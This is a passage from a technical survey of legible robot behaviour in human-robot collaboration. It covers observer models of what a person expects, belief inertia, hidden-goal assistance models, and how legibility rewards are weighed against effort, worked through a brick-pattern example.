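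Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, had found that people's impressions of their own and others' abilities can persist, as the beliefs about firefighters did, after they learn that the test results were false. Zhu and colleagues also cite Hodgkinson (1997), *Cognitive Inertia in a Turbulent Market*, a study of British estate agents which discusses the danger of people in business relying so heavily on their picture of the market that they notice changes too late.

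These studies make it plausible that a person will keep expecting pattern B despite contrary evidence, but they don't give a value for the coefficient. Anderson and colleagues took away old evidence, whereas the robot adds new evidence against a belief that may have been well founded last week. Anderson and colleagues also point out that sticking to a belief is often reasonable, since someone who reacted to every piece of contrary evidence would do badly. The effect of writing an explanation suggests that inertia varies between people. A worker who thinks they know why the job is B, perhaps because a regular customer likes yellow corners, may need more persuading than one who is only following habit.

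### People who see less than the robot

So far the model has assumed that the person sees everything the robot does. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa drop this assumption for arm movements in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*. Their model calculates the cost of a path as it appears in the person's two-dimensional view, then applies Bayes' rule as before. This can change which movement is clearest. If someone looks down from above at a robot hand reaching for the right-hand bottle of two, a swing to the right shows them which bottle it is heading for. Someone sitting to the side barely notices that swing. The more distant bottle looks higher from there, so a hand heading for it should swing upwards instead.

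They treat an obstacle in the line of sight similarly. While the hand is hidden, the modelled observer considers all the places it could have reached in that time, giving more weight to efficient movement. Once the hand reappears, the route it took behind the obstacle has no effect on the observer's belief. The robot should therefore exaggerate its motion where the person can see it and take the direct route where they can't.

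In online studies, movements planned for the viewer's position or for an obstacle scored higher for legibility than movements planned for someone who sees everything. With a simulated robot arm, planning for the viewpoint raised the share of correct guesses about its target from 20 to 44 per cent. In a simpler test with a moving dot, several people thought it was changing goals when its path curved down towards the target, because they had taken its earlier rise as a sign of distance. People in a real room have other cues to depth, so the flat view is a simplification.

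On the bench, the viewpoint matters more for the reach than for the choice of brick, because even someone as distracted as the walkers in Goyal and colleagues' paper could find the brick on the plate afterwards.

### People who have a different map

A person can also see the robot clearly and still misjudge what would be efficient. This is the commander's problem in the rescue example from Persiani and Hellström, where the map on the screen lacks the obstacles that the scout robot has detected. Their method translates the robot's planning problem into the version that the commander probably has in mind, and it estimates the commander's belief in that version. For each room, it calculates a ratio:

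ratio = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far

The likelihood of the actions grows exponentially with this ratio, which is 1 if the actions fit a best plan and smaller if they waste effort. A temperature parameter sets the growth rate, and a low temperature has the same effect as a high β.

In a hypothetical case, the robot's target room is 10 moves away on the commander's map, but rubble blocks that route and the robot's first steps commit it to a detour of 12 moves. On the commander's map, the ratio for this room is 10/12, or 0.83, so the detour is evidence against the room being the goal. On the robot's own map, 12 moves is the shortest route, so the ratio is 1. A robot using its own map would therefore wrongly predict that its goal was clear to the commander, who would be starting to suspect another room.

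The model's weak point is that its commander can revise their opinion only about the goal. A real commander who saw the robot turn suddenly in a seemingly empty corridor might guess that something was in the way. Baker and colleagues sketched a fuller model in which the observer also reasons about what the agent can perceive and what it believes, but did not implement it. Persiani and Hellström's translation can also leave out actions or details that the observer misses, though in simulation the effect varied between planning problems. Persiani and Hellström have not yet tested the method with people.

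A less tidy bench could produce the same kind of error. Suppose the near bin of red bricks is empty and only the robot knows this. The robot then has a good reason to fetch a brick from across the bench, but the person may take the long reach as a sign that its goal is not the one they expected.

### When the expected goal is missing from the list

All of these calculations divide the person's belief among the goals on the designer's list. If the person expects a goal that is not on the list, the probabilities still add up to one, so the output does not show that a goal is missing.

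Suppose the person actually built a fourth pattern last week, D, which the designer left out. D differs from A in a single brick that neither the person nor the robot has reached yet, so bricks s, u and v are each as probable under D as under A. The person gives A a probability of 0.2, D 0.7 and C 0.1. The robot considers only A, B and C, and because the person's red bricks also fit B, it has assigned the 0.7 to B. When the robot places the blue brick, the probability of A in its model rises to 0.46. But the brick fits D as well as A, so the person's probability for A stays at 0.20. The robot may go back to working efficiently while the person carries on building D.

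A list of possible goals that is too short can also make bizarre behaviour look clear. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, an office robot is going to fetch coffee, and the person watching thinks it may be fetching either coffee or mail. The robot cannot turn back, so after a long detour past the mail, coffee is the only listed goal it can still reach. The model then gives coffee a probability close to one, however absurd the route. A real person might conclude that the robot has some other errand or has broken down.

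Their remedy is to add a hypothesis for "none of these", under which every action is equally probable. It has a low prior, so it has little effect while the robot behaves sensibly. But an extremely inefficient route is so improbable under the listed goals that the extra hypothesis becomes the most probable. On the bench, suppose its prior is 0.05 and the other three are reduced in proportion. After the blue brick, its probability is 0.16, and A reaches only 0.38. Because the blue brick is not the most efficient choice for any pattern, using it as a signal always carries some risk that the person will think something is wrong.

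A user study in the 2020 version supports this idea. One group saw the robot take an odd route that ruled out the mail, and 27 of 30 people said it was fetching neither coffee nor mail. In the group that saw a direct route to the coffee, 28 of 31 named the goal correctly. But the researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and had placed a plant and a rubbish bin on the map. The study therefore shows that people readily reject the listed goals when they have a reason to consider others. They might do so less often with a robot whose jobs they know well. People who realise that the robot is trying to communicate may also tolerate a stranger route, but then the model has to include their beliefs about how the robot models them.

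A designer can check the robot's records for signs that the model's list of goals is incomplete. For each of the person's moves, multiplying each goal's prior by its likelihood and adding the results, before rescaling, gives the total probability that the model assigned to that move. In the example, this total would be low when the person lays the brick that belongs only to D. One low total may be a slip, but a series of them suggests that the person is following a pattern that isn't on the list. Another warning sign is that the person keeps making the same error after the model has given A a high probability.

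Designers can more easily find goals missing from their list before the robot goes into use, by asking people what they think it is doing without showing them the list. The sliders in Zhu and colleagues' experiment covered only the three possible patterns. That was enough because the experimenters had chosen the patterns, but the sliders could not have revealed that someone expected a fourth. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) used open questions about robots that were learning a task. Some observers thought the robot's goal was to learn about its surroundings, and one doubted that it had "any idea of a goal in mind". A designer who had listed only physical tasks would have missed both answers.

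Recent methods are also limited by needing the list to be written by hand. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot infers what the human is trying to do, but the designer has to specify a set of policies for each goal. The paper proposes that future versions learn, retrieve or generate these policies from demonstrations, language or vision-language models. It also leaves goals that change partway through to future work. This would happen on the bench if a new order arrived at midday and only the robot received it.

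## Estimating which goal the person expects

An observer model predicts how a person will read each brick, but its prediction depends on what they expect beforehand. The blue brick could correct someone who expects B, but would waste a trip if they already expect A. Persiani and Hellström's scout robot has a built-in model of the commander and needs no further input from the commander during the mission. The robot on the bench has more evidence of what the person expects, because the person answers each of its bricks with one of their own.

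### An assistant that has to guess the goal

The hidden-goal MDP began as a model of an assistant whose user knows what they want but doesn't tell it, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). At the start of each episode, the user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and keeps it until the end. The user and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, and it can pass if it has nothing useful to do. It shares the user's reward, which is higher when the user reaches the goal with less effort.

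If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which the user's responses are part of the transition rule. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore like a set of MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same states. The assistant is in one of them and cannot see which. Its evidence comes from the user's actions:

P(goal | all actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | state, goal) × P(goal | earlier actions)

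Fern and colleagues tried this with 12 students in a computer game. The player crossed a grid to fetch something, such as wood or gold, and had to open a door to enter each new square. The assistant tried to open the right door in advance. It saved players a little over half of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. Watching was enough to help here because a player's first few steps are usually good evidence of where they are going.

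### The same model with the knowledge reversed

Zhu and colleagues kept this structure but changed who knows what.

| | Fern and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the goal of the task | The person | The robot |
| Hidden variable | The goal the person is pursuing | The goal the person expects |
| Can the hidden variable change? | No | Yes, and the robot tries to change it |
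| What earns the robot a reward | Helping the person reach the goal | Making the true goal more probable to the person |

A round on the bench starts when the robot lays a brick. The person looks at the changed plate and replies. Zhu and colleagues assume that the person chooses greedily, by immediate reward under the pattern they expect. The likelihood formula from the observer model therefore applies to the person's moves too, with a separate rationality parameter. The robot then updates its belief b:

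new b(g′) ∝ Σ<sub>g</sub> P(person's brick | g) × P(g′ | g, robot's brick) × b(g)

Here g is the goal the person expected before the robot placed its brick, and g′ is the goal they expect afterward. The sum runs over every possible g. The first factor accounts for the evidence from the reply and also depends on the plate as the robot left it. The second factor is the inertia rule, which allows for the chance that the robot's brick changed the person's mind.

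Suppose the robot's belief is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for C. The robot lays a near red brick, and another like it is still in the bin. The person can now choose the near red brick s, the far red brick u or the blue brick v, with the same rewards as before and a rationality parameter of 1. They choose u. Multiplying the belief by the likelihoods of u gives 0.085 for A, 0.078 for B and 0.011 for C, which rescale to 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06.

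The robot can now almost rule out C, but it has learned very little about the mistake that matters, because brick u fits both A and B. A person who is quite certain of B could have laid it just as easily as someone who expects A. The blue brick would have been more informative, giving probabilities of 0.49 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.45 for C. The near red brick would have left each pattern at about a third.

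Assuming that the person is more efficient doesn't help. As the designer raises the rationality parameter, the probabilities after u only approach 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B, the same 4 to 3 ratio that the robot started with.

These figures cover only the evidence from the reply. Once the robot's own brick is included, the full update with an inertia coefficient of 0.7 gives 0.39 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.20 for C. B is now more likely than A, partly because the near red brick fits B slightly better and partly because a coefficient of 0.7 makes the modelled person change their mind rather easily. Someone who expects A has about a one in three chance of giving it up after seeing a red brick that gives almost no evidence about the goal. Raising the coefficient would stop this drift, but it would also make the modelled person slower to learn from the blue brick, since one number controls both.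 At a coefficient of 1 the person never changes their mind, and the update becomes the formula for the assistant.

The formula also assumes that the person's reply reflects what they expected before the robot's latest brick. If the person sees the blue brick, realises that the job is A and acts on this at once, the robot will infer that they probably expected A already. This makes little difference to the robot's next move, but it means the records don't reliably show which bricks changed people's minds.

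There is some evidence that the estimates were good enough in practice. In one condition, Zhu and colleagues replaced the robot's estimate with the beliefs that participants reported on the sliders. The questionnaire had four items, covering efficiency, helpfulness and how the robot responded to doubts and errors, and none differed significantly between this condition and the one in which the robot estimated the beliefs. The experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and Zhu and colleagues say a further test would be needed to show that the two conditions are equivalent.

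### Learning how a particular person works

The greedy assumption is a reasonable starting point for a stranger, but people have habits. Some players of the door game always took the same route to a goal, whatever the assistant did. Fern and colleagues therefore start from near-optimal behaviour and adjust it to the individual. They treat the initial prediction as a number of moves already seen, then add the person's real moves as they occur.

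On the bench, the initial probability that someone expecting B will choose u is 0.26. If the designer gives this prediction the weight of ten moves, it counts as 2.6 choices of u. If the robot then watches the person make ten such choices and they take u six times, the new estimate is (2.6 + 6)/20, or 0.43.

This works for an assistant because the goal becomes known at the end, when the user opens the folder or picks up the gold. The robot on the bench can't tell from the finished plate which goal the person expected, because the plate shows A every day, even when the person spent the first ten minutes building B. If the robot used finished plates as labels, it would learn that people who expect A often lay yellow bricks. It would need some other record of what the person was expecting, such as answers on a slider during a training period.

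The robot's belief can also include uncertainty about the person's habits. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a card-sorting rule to a virtual learner. The learner tracked what the teacher thought it knew, using several models of the teacher with different biases, and gave more weight to the models that predicted the teacher's moves. If the teacher seemed to misjudge what the learner knew, the learner told them what it was still unsure about.

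The 30 teachers in the analysis chose more informative cards after this feedback than they did with learners that had no such model, and they rated the feedback more useful. They did not feel more confident about what the learner knew. On the bench, the same approach would have the robot consider several possible inertia coefficients at once. If the person kept building B after seeing the blue brick, the robot would assign more probability to the higher coefficients.

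Callaghan and colleagues use their nested model only to track beliefs, because planning ahead with it would take too much computation.

### What is proved about planning

Updating the belief takes a few multiplications, but finding the best plan is much harder. Fern and Tadepalli proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an assistant has a plan that reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps, even when the outcome of every action is certain. Miura and Zilberstein's planning problem is also PSPACE-complete. An ordinary POMDP with certain outcomes belongs to a class that is generally thought to be easier. The hidden-goal version stays hard because the user may still act at random.

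The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The assistant and the user take turns setting variables to true or false, and the user chooses by tossing a coin. The hidden goal is one clause of a formula, and the assistant is rewarded if that clause is true. The assistant can be sure of the reward only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins fall. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is PSPACE-complete.

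In this puzzle, the user's moves give no information about the goal until it is too late to use it. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. The theorem gives designers a reason not to expect an exact planner that handles every task. It doesn't show that exact planning is infeasible for a plate with a dozen bricks, or that approximate plans will be bad.

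Zhu and colleagues cite the theorem as their reason for approximating. Strictly, it applies only to the assistant's problem. The proof depends on being free to choose the rewards, and a legibility reward is much more restricted. The reversed problem might therefore be easier, though it would be unwise to count on that.

In a restricted class of problems that Fern and Tadepalli call helper action MDPs, a simple rule provably does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. At each step, the assistant offers the help that suits the most probable group of goals among those the user's actions have not ruled out. In these problems, the user can manage well enough alone, always accepts help that suits their goal, and loses nothing by ignoring help that doesn't. Opening doors is an example, since a wrongly opened door does no harm. Exact planning can still be PSPACE-complete in this class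 if the environment behaves randomly.

The rule works because each refusal rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. If the assistant initially gave the user's goal a probability of p, the user will refuse at most log₂(1/p) offers. This limit is 1.58 for three equally probable goals, which means at most one refusal, and for 30 it means at most four. Even if the assistant initially gave the user's goal a probability of only one in eight, there can be at most three refusals. For some tasks, no assistant can average fewer than ½ log₂ n refusals, where n is the number of goals, so there is limited room for a better rule.

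This guarantee does not carry over to legibility. A person who expects pattern B may not accept a blue brick as help, and may take it off the plate. Fetching the brick also takes extra movement, since the robot has to reach across the bench. More fundamentally, the halving argument needs a fixed goal, so that a folder stays ruled out once a user's action has excluded it. A person at the bench can stop expecting pattern B in one round and return to it two rounds later. A designer can still use a short-sighted rule for legibility, but has to test it, because the theorem gives no bound on how long the person will go on expecting the wrong pattern.

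### When it is safe to assume that doubt will soon disappear

For tasks outside the restricted class, Fern and colleagues use a common shortcut. They calculate how good each action would be under each goal, assuming that the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards, and then average these values, weighted by the current belief. Because of this assumption, the assistant never acts in order to find out the goal. When the belief is split between several goals, it often does nothing.

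In simulations of the door game, searching further ahead increased the share of actions saved from 54 to 62 per cent, but it also increased the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of tasks in which the shortcut is exact. As in the work on assistants, the person knows the goal and the robot has to infer it. In the paper's example, the person and the robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked one block on another. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top.

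A block at the side fits both shapes. If the robot assumes the person is simply building efficiently, a side block can raise the probability it assigns to the first shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), even if the person is perfectly efficient. With b = 0.2, this gives 0.33, so the robot still assigns the second shape a higher probability and puts its own block on top. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side. Either way they build the second shape, and no move by the person could have prevented it.

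The robot does better if it assumes that the person placed the block with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clearer by putting the block on top, without losing anything. A block at the side is therefore evidence for the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single move reveals the goal when two conditions hold. Every goal must have its own signal, a move that a person reasoning in this way would choose for that goal and no other. Giving the signal must also leave the two no worse off than the best plan they could have followed if the robot had known the goal. The proof assumes perfectly rational players, and the authors leave moves that signal more than one goal to future work.

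The brick task meets neither condition in any obvious way. The person who expects B assumes the robot has the same instructions, and lays a red brick because the pattern needs one, not to tell the robot anything. A robot that treated the brick as a deliberate message would be mistaken. Signals from the robot to the person have a different problem, because the blue brick fits C as well as A and takes more effort to fetch than a nearby red one. The robot should therefore expect to stay unsure of the person's goal for several rounds, and may have to act to resolve that uncertainty.

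### Getting the person to show what they expect

Zhu and colleagues argue that their robot needs no special actions for gathering information, because a legible action already makes the person more likely to infer the true goal. But a legible action gives information to the person, and the robot still has to find out whether they inferred the goal. The blue brick happens to help with this too, because someone who still expects B has a reason to remove it.

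A robot can learn from a person's reactions before the person acts on the task. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding eye gaze and hand gestures to the robot's observations, and a hand hovering over the yellow bricks would reveal B a moment before the mistake. In *I Need to Pass Through!* (Fujioka, Liu and Kanda, 2024), a humanoid robot moved through a shop with aisles 75 centimetres wide. As it approached a customer, it estimated from their reactions how well they had understood that it needed to get past, and chose its next movement accordingly.

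The test lasted six days, and the analysis covered the behaviour of 50 customers. The robot had an opportunity to pass 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent when it simply moved and then waited for people to make space. This is a large difference in a real setting, but the more successful version both estimated understanding and moved more expressively, so the comparison doesn't show how much the estimate contributed.

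A robot can also create situations in which the person's next action will reveal their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* defines a critical decision point as a situation in which people with different goals would act in clearly different ways. To find these points, the robot predicts the person's next action under each goal and adds up the disagreement between the predictions for every pair of goals. It then looks a few moves ahead for a path that leads to high disagreement without interfering with the task.

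In a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, the robot usually did best by doing the jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching water or a spoon. This left the person with the steps that set their recipe apart. A meal took 18.7 steps on average, and the robot's attempts to help added only 0.7. A method that maximized immediate information gain added 7.0, partly because it committed to specific ingredients too soon. A method that updated its belief without steering the person added 11.0. The simulated cooks followed the recipes without errors. The researchers tested a real robot on only two meals, and one of them played the cook.

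The same idea worked in hide-and-seek, where the other player doesn't want to be understood. The robot showed itself so that the hider would dodge, then moved out of view and watched which way the hider went next.

The shared jobs on the bench are the red bricks. If the robot finishes the red row, the person will soon have to choose a corner brick. Blue would suggest that they expect A, yellow would show that they expect B, and someone expecting C might start taking red bricks off. The robot therefore learns most about the person's expectation by making the moves that reveal least about the goal. An efficient robot that keeps laying nearby red bricks runs this test by accident. But a person who expects B reveals it by laying a yellow brick, which is the error that legible actions are supposed to prevent.

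The cooking robot had no such conflict, because it needed to learn the goal and the person already knew it. A robot that knows the goal has less use for such a test, which makes sense mainly when the robot is very unsure whether the person needs correcting and a wrong brick is easy to remove. If the parts were glued, the robot would do better to fetch the blue brick straight away and risk telling the person something they already knew.

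The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) waits even longer, saying nothing about a false belief until the belief stops the person from continuing the task. In one example, a man is wrong about where an apple is, and the robot brings it to him from the refrigerator only after he has failed to find it. On the bench, expecting B does no harm while there are red bricks left to lay, and the person may notice the blue corner in time without any special effort by the robot. Waiting until they are stuck would be too late, though, because they can finish all of B, the wrong pattern, without meeting any obstacle.

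## Scoring actions for clarity and for cost

Once the robot suspects that the person expects B, it has to decide whether choosing the blue brick would add enough clarity to justify the longer reach. A legibility reward combines the observer model's probabilities for A, B and C into one number, which lets the robot rank the bricks and weigh clarity against effort.

### Three legibility rewards

The oldest of the three rewards scores a whole movement. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), average the probability of the true goal over the duration of the movement and give the early moments more weight:

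legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the total duration, so the weight T − t falls steadily to zero. Clarity is worth little near the end because everyone knows the goal by the time the hand touches the object. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses these weights to measure legibility.

Suppose the robot has four moves, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Placing the blue brick raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8, where it stays. If the robot places that brick first, the score is 0.80. If it places the brick third, the score is 0.38, although the unweighted average of the four probabilities would be 0.50.

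Zhu and colleagues score one action at a time. They take the probability of the true goal and subtract a penalty for the wrong ones:

legibility reward = P(true goal | action) − w × (sum of P(wrong goal | action) over the wrong goals)

The probabilities come from the observer model, including its inertia coefficient, so they depend on the plate and on the goal the person currently expects. The weight w sets how heavily the robot is penalised when the person believes something wrong. The robot sums these rewards over the task and discounts later ones, which again favours early clarity.

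When the sum covers every wrong goal, the reward equals (1 + w) × P(true goal) − w, where w is the penalty weight, because the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. Changing w therefore never changes which brick scores highest on a single move. It does change the probability at which the reward turns positive (0.5 when w is 1), which matters once the robot adds up rewards over many moves.

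The third reward compares the true goal with its closest rival. *Legible Shared Autonomy* uses it for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, where the arm's movement has to show which object the robot thinks the person wants. On the bench, the true goal takes the place of that guess:

legibility = log P(action | true goal) − log (largest P(action | rival goal))

The score is positive if the action is more probable under the true goal than under every rival. It depends only on the rival most easily confused with the true goal, so ruling out a goal that was already easy to dismiss does not raise it. The designers wanted a score that the robot could recalculate 30 times a second, because a user's next push on the joystick is unpredictable and a score for a whole planned path would soon be out of date.

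An action can score well on any of these rewards by fitting the true goal well or by fitting the other goals badly. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) makes this distinction for movement. The blue brick scores well mostly because it fits B badly.

### The three bricks compared

We apply the rewards to the near red brick s, the far red brick u and the blue corner brick v, with the same likelihoods as in the observer model. The person expects B, the inertia coefficient is 0.6, the plate so far favours none of the patterns, and w is 1. A single brick has no path to average over, so the time-weighted score reduces to the probability of A.

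| Brick | Probability of A | 2017 reward, all three goals | 2017 reward, A against B only | Log ratio to closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (near, red) | 0.17 | −0.66 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| u (far, red) | 0.21 | −0.59 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| v (far, blue) | 0.37 | −0.27 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

The fourth column shows the version that Zhu and colleagues use to train a policy against one misconception at a time. With only A and B on the list, the two red bricks score the same because each fits both patterns equally well. The blue brick scores 0.60, which looks like a clear success. With all three patterns on the list, it is still the best brick, but its score is negative.

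Part of the difference comes from the inertia rule, under which a person who expects B keeps a weight of 0.6 on it. The other 0.4 all goes to A in the two-goal list but is split between A and C in the longer one. If A had a weight of only 0.2 in the two-goal list, the blue brick would score 0.34 instead of 0.60.

The rest of the difference comes from C. The blue brick is strong evidence against B and lowers its probability to 0.18. But the brick fits C slightly better than A, so it raises C to 0.45 and A to only 0.37. The person gives up B but is then more likely to adopt C, which is also wrong, than A, the right pattern. A reward that compares only A and B counts this as a success.

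The next brick may not correct the person's mistake. Suppose the person now expects C, and the robot chooses the far red brick, which fits A and B but not C. The example is symmetrical, so the probabilities are the same with B and C exchanged: 0.37 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.18 for C. In a model where the person uses only the latest brick, the robot could keep switching them between expecting B and expecting C. Only A fits both bricks. If the person remembers both, starts with 0.6 on B and 0.2 on each of the others, and the likelihoods stay the same, the probability of A rises to 0.55 after the second brick.

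Zhu and colleagues' robot can change its policy once the person starts laying green bricks, but by then at least one brick is wrong. A designer who knows that C shares the blue corner could avoid this error by scoring the bricks against all three patterns from the start.

The same problem makes the direct path to the middle of three objects the clearest under Dragan and Srinivasa's score, because a swing away from the left-hand object would suggest the right-hand one.

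The last column of the table shows a different weakness. All three bricks tie at −0.20 because each has a rival that explains it slightly better than A does. The rival is C for the blue brick and B for the far red brick. The log ratio treats these rivals equally, even though the person expects B and has hardly considered C. This is harmless when the robot has no idea what the person expects, but the bench robot has an estimate of this.

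An easy way to include the estimate is to multiply each likelihood by the weight the person gives that goal before taking the logarithm. This leaves the blue brick at −0.20 and lowers both red bricks to −1.30. The score then measures how far A is behind the person's most probable wrong goal after they see the brick. Leaving out the person's expectation has a similar effect on rewards that use probabilities. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* simplifies its reward by assuming that all goals are equally probable beforehand. On the bench, this would give the far red brick and the blue brick the same score, with A at 0.42 after either one, even though the red brick would be a poor choice for someone who already expects B.

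### Exaggeration and pointless loops

All three rewards measure only clarity, so a robot that maximises one of them alone will make its behaviour as clear as it can, however strange the result.

Dragan and Srinivasa discovered this when they had a computer repeatedly improve a path towards one of two objects. They proved that, with a cost based on squared speed, moving any point of the path further from the wrong object always raises the score, so the optimiser can widen the swing for ever. With cost measured as path length, as in the earlier example of two objects 2 units apart, the remaining distances to the two objects can never differ by more than 2 units. The probability of the target at the halfway point therefore cannot exceed 0.88. But a wider swing always brings the probability a little closer to that limit, so without a penalty for length the robot would still choose the widest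 swing available.

When a task is made of separate moves, the robot can also raise its score by adding moves. In the four-move example, placing the blue brick third gave 0.38. If the robot then adds four useless moves at the end, while the person still gives A a probability of 0.8, the weights run from 8 down to 1 and the score rises to 0.55. The score rises only because the confusing start is a smaller share of a longer task, and the person doesn't learn anything sooner.

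Persiani and Hellström score a plan by averaging its legibility over all its steps with equal weight, which can also reward unnecessary steps. In some of their planning problems, loops of actions could raise legibility without limit, and plans grew to three to six times the necessary length.

An agent can also use loops to repeat evidence of its goal. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) simulated an agent in a maze with three possible goals, where the observer could see it only in a single row. An agent heading for the left-hand goal walked to the leftmost visible square, stepped out of sight and came back several times before going on. Each appearance fitted the left-hand goal better than the others, and the modelled observer treated each one as new evidence. A real observer would probably start to wonder what the agent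 was doing. The agent looped only when it still had a long way to go, because it would then benefit for longer from having convinced the observer.

In that study, the legibility reward was a penalty that shrank as the observer's belief approached the truth. It could never be positive, so the agent gained nothing by delaying. But once the observer was nearly certain, the legibility penalty for waiting was close to zero, and the agent might never have reached its goal. Lepers and colleagues show that adding a fixed penalty per move, however small, is enough to guarantee arrival when future rewards are not discounted. It doesn't remove the loops, because the agent that kept returning to the same square already received a small penalty for every step.

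The 2017 reward needs a larger penalty per move, because it can be positive. Suppose each move scores 0.60 and each later reward counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. Finishing in three more moves would then be worth 1.63, while continuing forever, perhaps by taking bricks off and putting them back, would be worth 6.00. The robot would prefer to continue forever unless the penalty was at least 0.60 per move.

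### Ways of including the cost

The most direct remedy is a weighted sum. *Legible Shared Autonomy* has the robot choose the action that maximises

λ × legibility + task performance

where task performance is minus the distance that would remain to the goal after the action. With λ at zero, the robot moves as efficiently as it can, and a larger λ makes it accept more of a detour for the sake of clarity.

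The reach for the right-hand object shows how much the weight affects the scores. In the table below, the score is the probability of the target at the halfway point, minus a weight times the path's extra length. Extra length is a fraction of the direct path's length, so 0.12 means 12 per cent longer.

| Halfway point | Probability of target | Extra length | Score, weight 0.1 | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 2 |
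|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the direct path | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** |
| 3 units to the right | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.72 | **0.68** | 0.50 |
| 6 units to the right | 0.82 | 0.48 | **0.77** | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| 12 units to the right | 0.86 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −2.13 |

The first 3 units of swing add a lot of clarity for a short detour, while the last 6 add very little and make the path two and a half times as long as the direct one. Even a small penalty on path length rules out the widest swing. If the penalty is large, it rules out every swing, and the robot goes back to a path from which the observer learns almost nothing.

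Dragan and Srinivasa instead cap the cost and let the optimiser make the path as legible as it can within that limit. With a cap of 20 per cent extra length, the optimiser would choose the 3-unit swing in the table above. They call the permitted region a "trust region", because their model of the observer is reliable only while the movement stays reasonably close to what people expect.

Caps and penalties are closely related. When a path reaches the cap, the optimiser's next step is the same as if it were maximising legibility minus λ times cost, with λ calculated from the cap. To set a cap, the designer needs to know how long the path may take, which a factory manager can probably say, whereas setting a penalty means deciding how many seconds a given gain in probability is worth. A cap also lets the robot use the whole allowance for a tiny gain in clarity, which a penalty would prevent.

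Persiani and Hellström penalize the number of steps in a plan. Their method generates different plans that all reach the true goal, then picks the one with the highest value of legibility minus γ × plan length. This penalizes loops directly, since each pass through a loop adds steps.

An objective that combines legibility with other terms can easily penalize the same thing twice. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) uses Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility measure but leaves out the penalty on long paths, because another part of its objective already discourages them.

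A designer can also set a required level of clarity and look for the lowest-cost plan that meets it. Sreedharan and colleagues define a plan as j-legible if it reaches the true goal and leaves the observer with at most j goals that fit what they have seen. The definition applies to the observer's belief at the end of the plan, when a finished plate would give the answer away, so on the bench it would be more useful to apply it after the first two bricks. Two near red bricks leave all three patterns possible. A near red brick and the blue one leave A and C. The far red brick and the blue one leave only A, so a robot that has to achieve j = 1 must make both long reaches. Once a plan meets the requirement, further exaggeration has no benefit, which removes the incentive for absurd behaviour. But the test is all or nothing, and it doesn't distinguish a pattern that the person considers very unlikely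 from one they firmly expect.

Zhu and colleagues do not include a separate penalty for effort in the legibility reward. The length of a reach affects the reward only through what the person infers. The robot limits its effort by returning to the efficient policy once the person seems to have understood.

### Choosing the weight

A weight can only be interpreted alongside its units. *Legible Shared Autonomy* used weights of 5 and 10 in a simulation that measured distance in pixels, and a weight of 1 on a real arm. The smaller weight does not show that clarity mattered less on the real arm, because distances there were on a different scale. Expressing the cost as a fraction of the efficient plan's cost, as in the table of swings, makes a weight easier to interpret and reuse in another task.

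If the scale is wrong, a legibility score can measure something other than legibility. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten published scores with the guesses of 640 people who watched a robot arm reach for one of three objects. Each person saw one of eight movements, stopped at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way and then shown in full. Most scores correlated only moderately with the share of correct guesses, at around 0.5. Some scores that subtracted path length had negative correlations, so they tended to be lower for movements that people understood better.

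Wallkotter and colleagues explain that people guess better after seeing more of a movement, but a longer clip also covers a longer path, and the length term outweighed the clarity term. This comparison put length penalties at a disadvantage, since a robot normally chooses between complete paths to the goal, not between clips of different lengths. It still suggests that a designer can check any combined score by ranking a handful of actions with and without the cost term. If the two rankings have nothing in common, the score mostly measures cost.

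The best evidence for how much exaggeration people accept comes from Dragan and Srinivasa's test of different cost caps. They made videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, with the cost capped at the minimum or at one of six values from 10 to 320. They analysed answers from 297 people, each of whom watched one slow video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. Scores for speed and accuracy rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had predicted that scores would fall at 320, but they did not fall significantly, because many people decided at the very start of the wide swing or waited until the end.

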